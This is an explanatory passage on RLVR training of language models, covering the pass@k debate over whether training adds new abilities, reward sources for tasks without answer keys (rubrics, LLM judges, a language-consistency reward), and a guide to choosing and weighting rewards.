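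The two trends can occur together if training concentrates on what the model already does fairly well. Suppose the base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. The success rate on problem B can fall because most groups of 16 attempts at it contain no success to reinforce, while updates for other problems keep changing the same weights.

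The base model that Yue and colleagues tested solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained one 20, including one the base model had missed. On just two problems, they also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them typical of what the base model was already likely to write. A small KL penalty didn't preserve the rarer solutions. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

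Fine-tuning a small model on solutions from a stronger one, known as distillation, did raise the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR differs because the policy learns only from its own samples. There are so many possible texts that pretraining has to guide the search. It also limits the search, because text far from what the pretrained model tends to write is usually nonsense and earns no reward. DQN and AlphaZero started from random play, so they did not have this limit.

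Chen and colleagues reply that pass@256 is a poor measure of what training adds. If a problem yields one success in eight attempts, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. In their 20-pass run, between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Overall pass@256 can fall even when the model improves on particular problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model never solved in 256 attempts, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

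They also tested this directly by updating the model, with rewards of +1 and −1, only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, whereas updates on problems with more successes lowered it. The argument about saturation is slightly too strong, because one success in eight can be luck. If the true success rate is 1%, pass@256 is 92% and can still improve. But the experiment is good evidence that the decline comes from how developers usually choose problems and isn't inevitable with RLVR.

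*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple steps lets a model combine them into solutions that the base model lacked. This is plausible because improvements on each step multiply. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time, which is in practice a new ability even though the base model already had the skill for each step.

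Studies of models' internal workings also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and takes them as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the model. A feature can also start to matter for reasoning without giving the model a new skill.

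Other work studies when training adds more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, the outcome depends on how close the task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Training sharpens what the model can already do, and may produce new behaviour near that limit.

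The phrase "already in the base model" is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. A player choosing Go moves at random has a tiny chance of reproducing any game AlphaZero played, but random play doesn't contain AlphaZero's skill. Yue and colleagues therefore count only what a base model can do in a realistic number of attempts, up to 1,024. By that standard, the RLVR runs they studied mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do. Those runs used models of up to 32 billion parameters and were mostly short, so they don't establish what longer runs on larger models can add.

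Losing rare solutions matters to a developer whenever the finished system makes many attempts and a checker picks the best. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting both the final score and the number of problems that the base model could solve but the trained model can't. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

### Tasks without an answer key

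Many tasks have no answer key but have some part that a program can check. For example, DeepSeek rewarded a model for consistent language by measuring the share of words in its reasoning that belonged to the intended language. If that language is English, a text with 180 English words out of 200 gets 0.9. In a test on a smaller model, the reward stopped the mixing of languages. Mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower, a loss the researchers accepted because people prefer readable reasoning.

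A language model can compare a short answer with a reference. DeepSeek used V3 this way to select training examples when simple rules couldn't match their answers to the reference. This task is easier than a reward model's because the judge only has to decide whether two answers agree, not what makes an answer good.

For longer answers, a rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria. The 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards* reported that training with rubrics gave scores up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, on a medical benchmark than training on a judge's single overall mark for each answer. The benchmark also grades answers by rubrics, so the result is mainly evidence that a policy can learn to meet written criteria. It doesn't establish whether patients or doctors would find the answers better.

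Moonshot AI's report on its model Kimi K2 (2025) describes a way to connect checkable and uncheckable tasks. For open-ended requests, the model acts as the judge, using rubrics to compare its own answers, and its judgements serve as the reward. Concurrent training on problems with verifiable answers also updates the judge. This should keep the judge accurate where there are facts to check, but it can't show that the judge evaluates poems well.

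### Choosing a reward source

The table gives a reasonable first choice for common kinds of task.

| Task | First choice | In its favour | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer, code with tests, formal proofs | Program | Consistent, needs no retraining, allows long training | Lucky answers and gaps in the tests |
| Short answers that can take many forms | Language model with a reference answer | Accepts different wordings | The judge accepts a wrong answer that resembles the reference |
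| Advice, reports and explanations | Rubric | The developer can see which criterion an answer failed | The rubric omits something important |
| Tone, humour and general helpfulness | Reward model trained on comparisons | Captures preferences that people can't put into rules | Over-optimisation |
| Requests with both checkable and uncheckable parts | Mixture | Each part gets a suitable test | One reward outweighs another |

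Laboratories that publish their methods mostly report combining checking programs with other training signals. R1's final stage used checking programs, two reward models and the language reward. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, lists rules, a model that compares answers with references, and a reward model trained on preferences. Tülu 3 trained on preferences and verifiable rewards in separate stages.

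If a developer adds a reward model's style score to a checking program's reward, the style score can outweigh correctness. Suppose the program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct but dull answer with a style score of 0.2 gets 1.2 in total, and a wrong but polished one with a style score of 1.5 gets 1.5, so the update would favour the wrong answer. The developer can give style a smaller weight, or count it only when the answer is correct, which reduces the wrong answer's total to 0. DeepSeek largely avoided this problem by using different rewards for reasoning problems and general requests.

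The choice of reward also affects how long to train. Training on a program's reward can continue for thousands of updates if somebody regularly reads the highest-scoring answers and replaces problems that have become too easy. With a learned reward, a short final stage is safer. DeepSeek's example suggests continuing to run the programming and mathematics tests during that stage, because a fall in those scores can reveal over-optimisation that doesn't show up in the learned reward.
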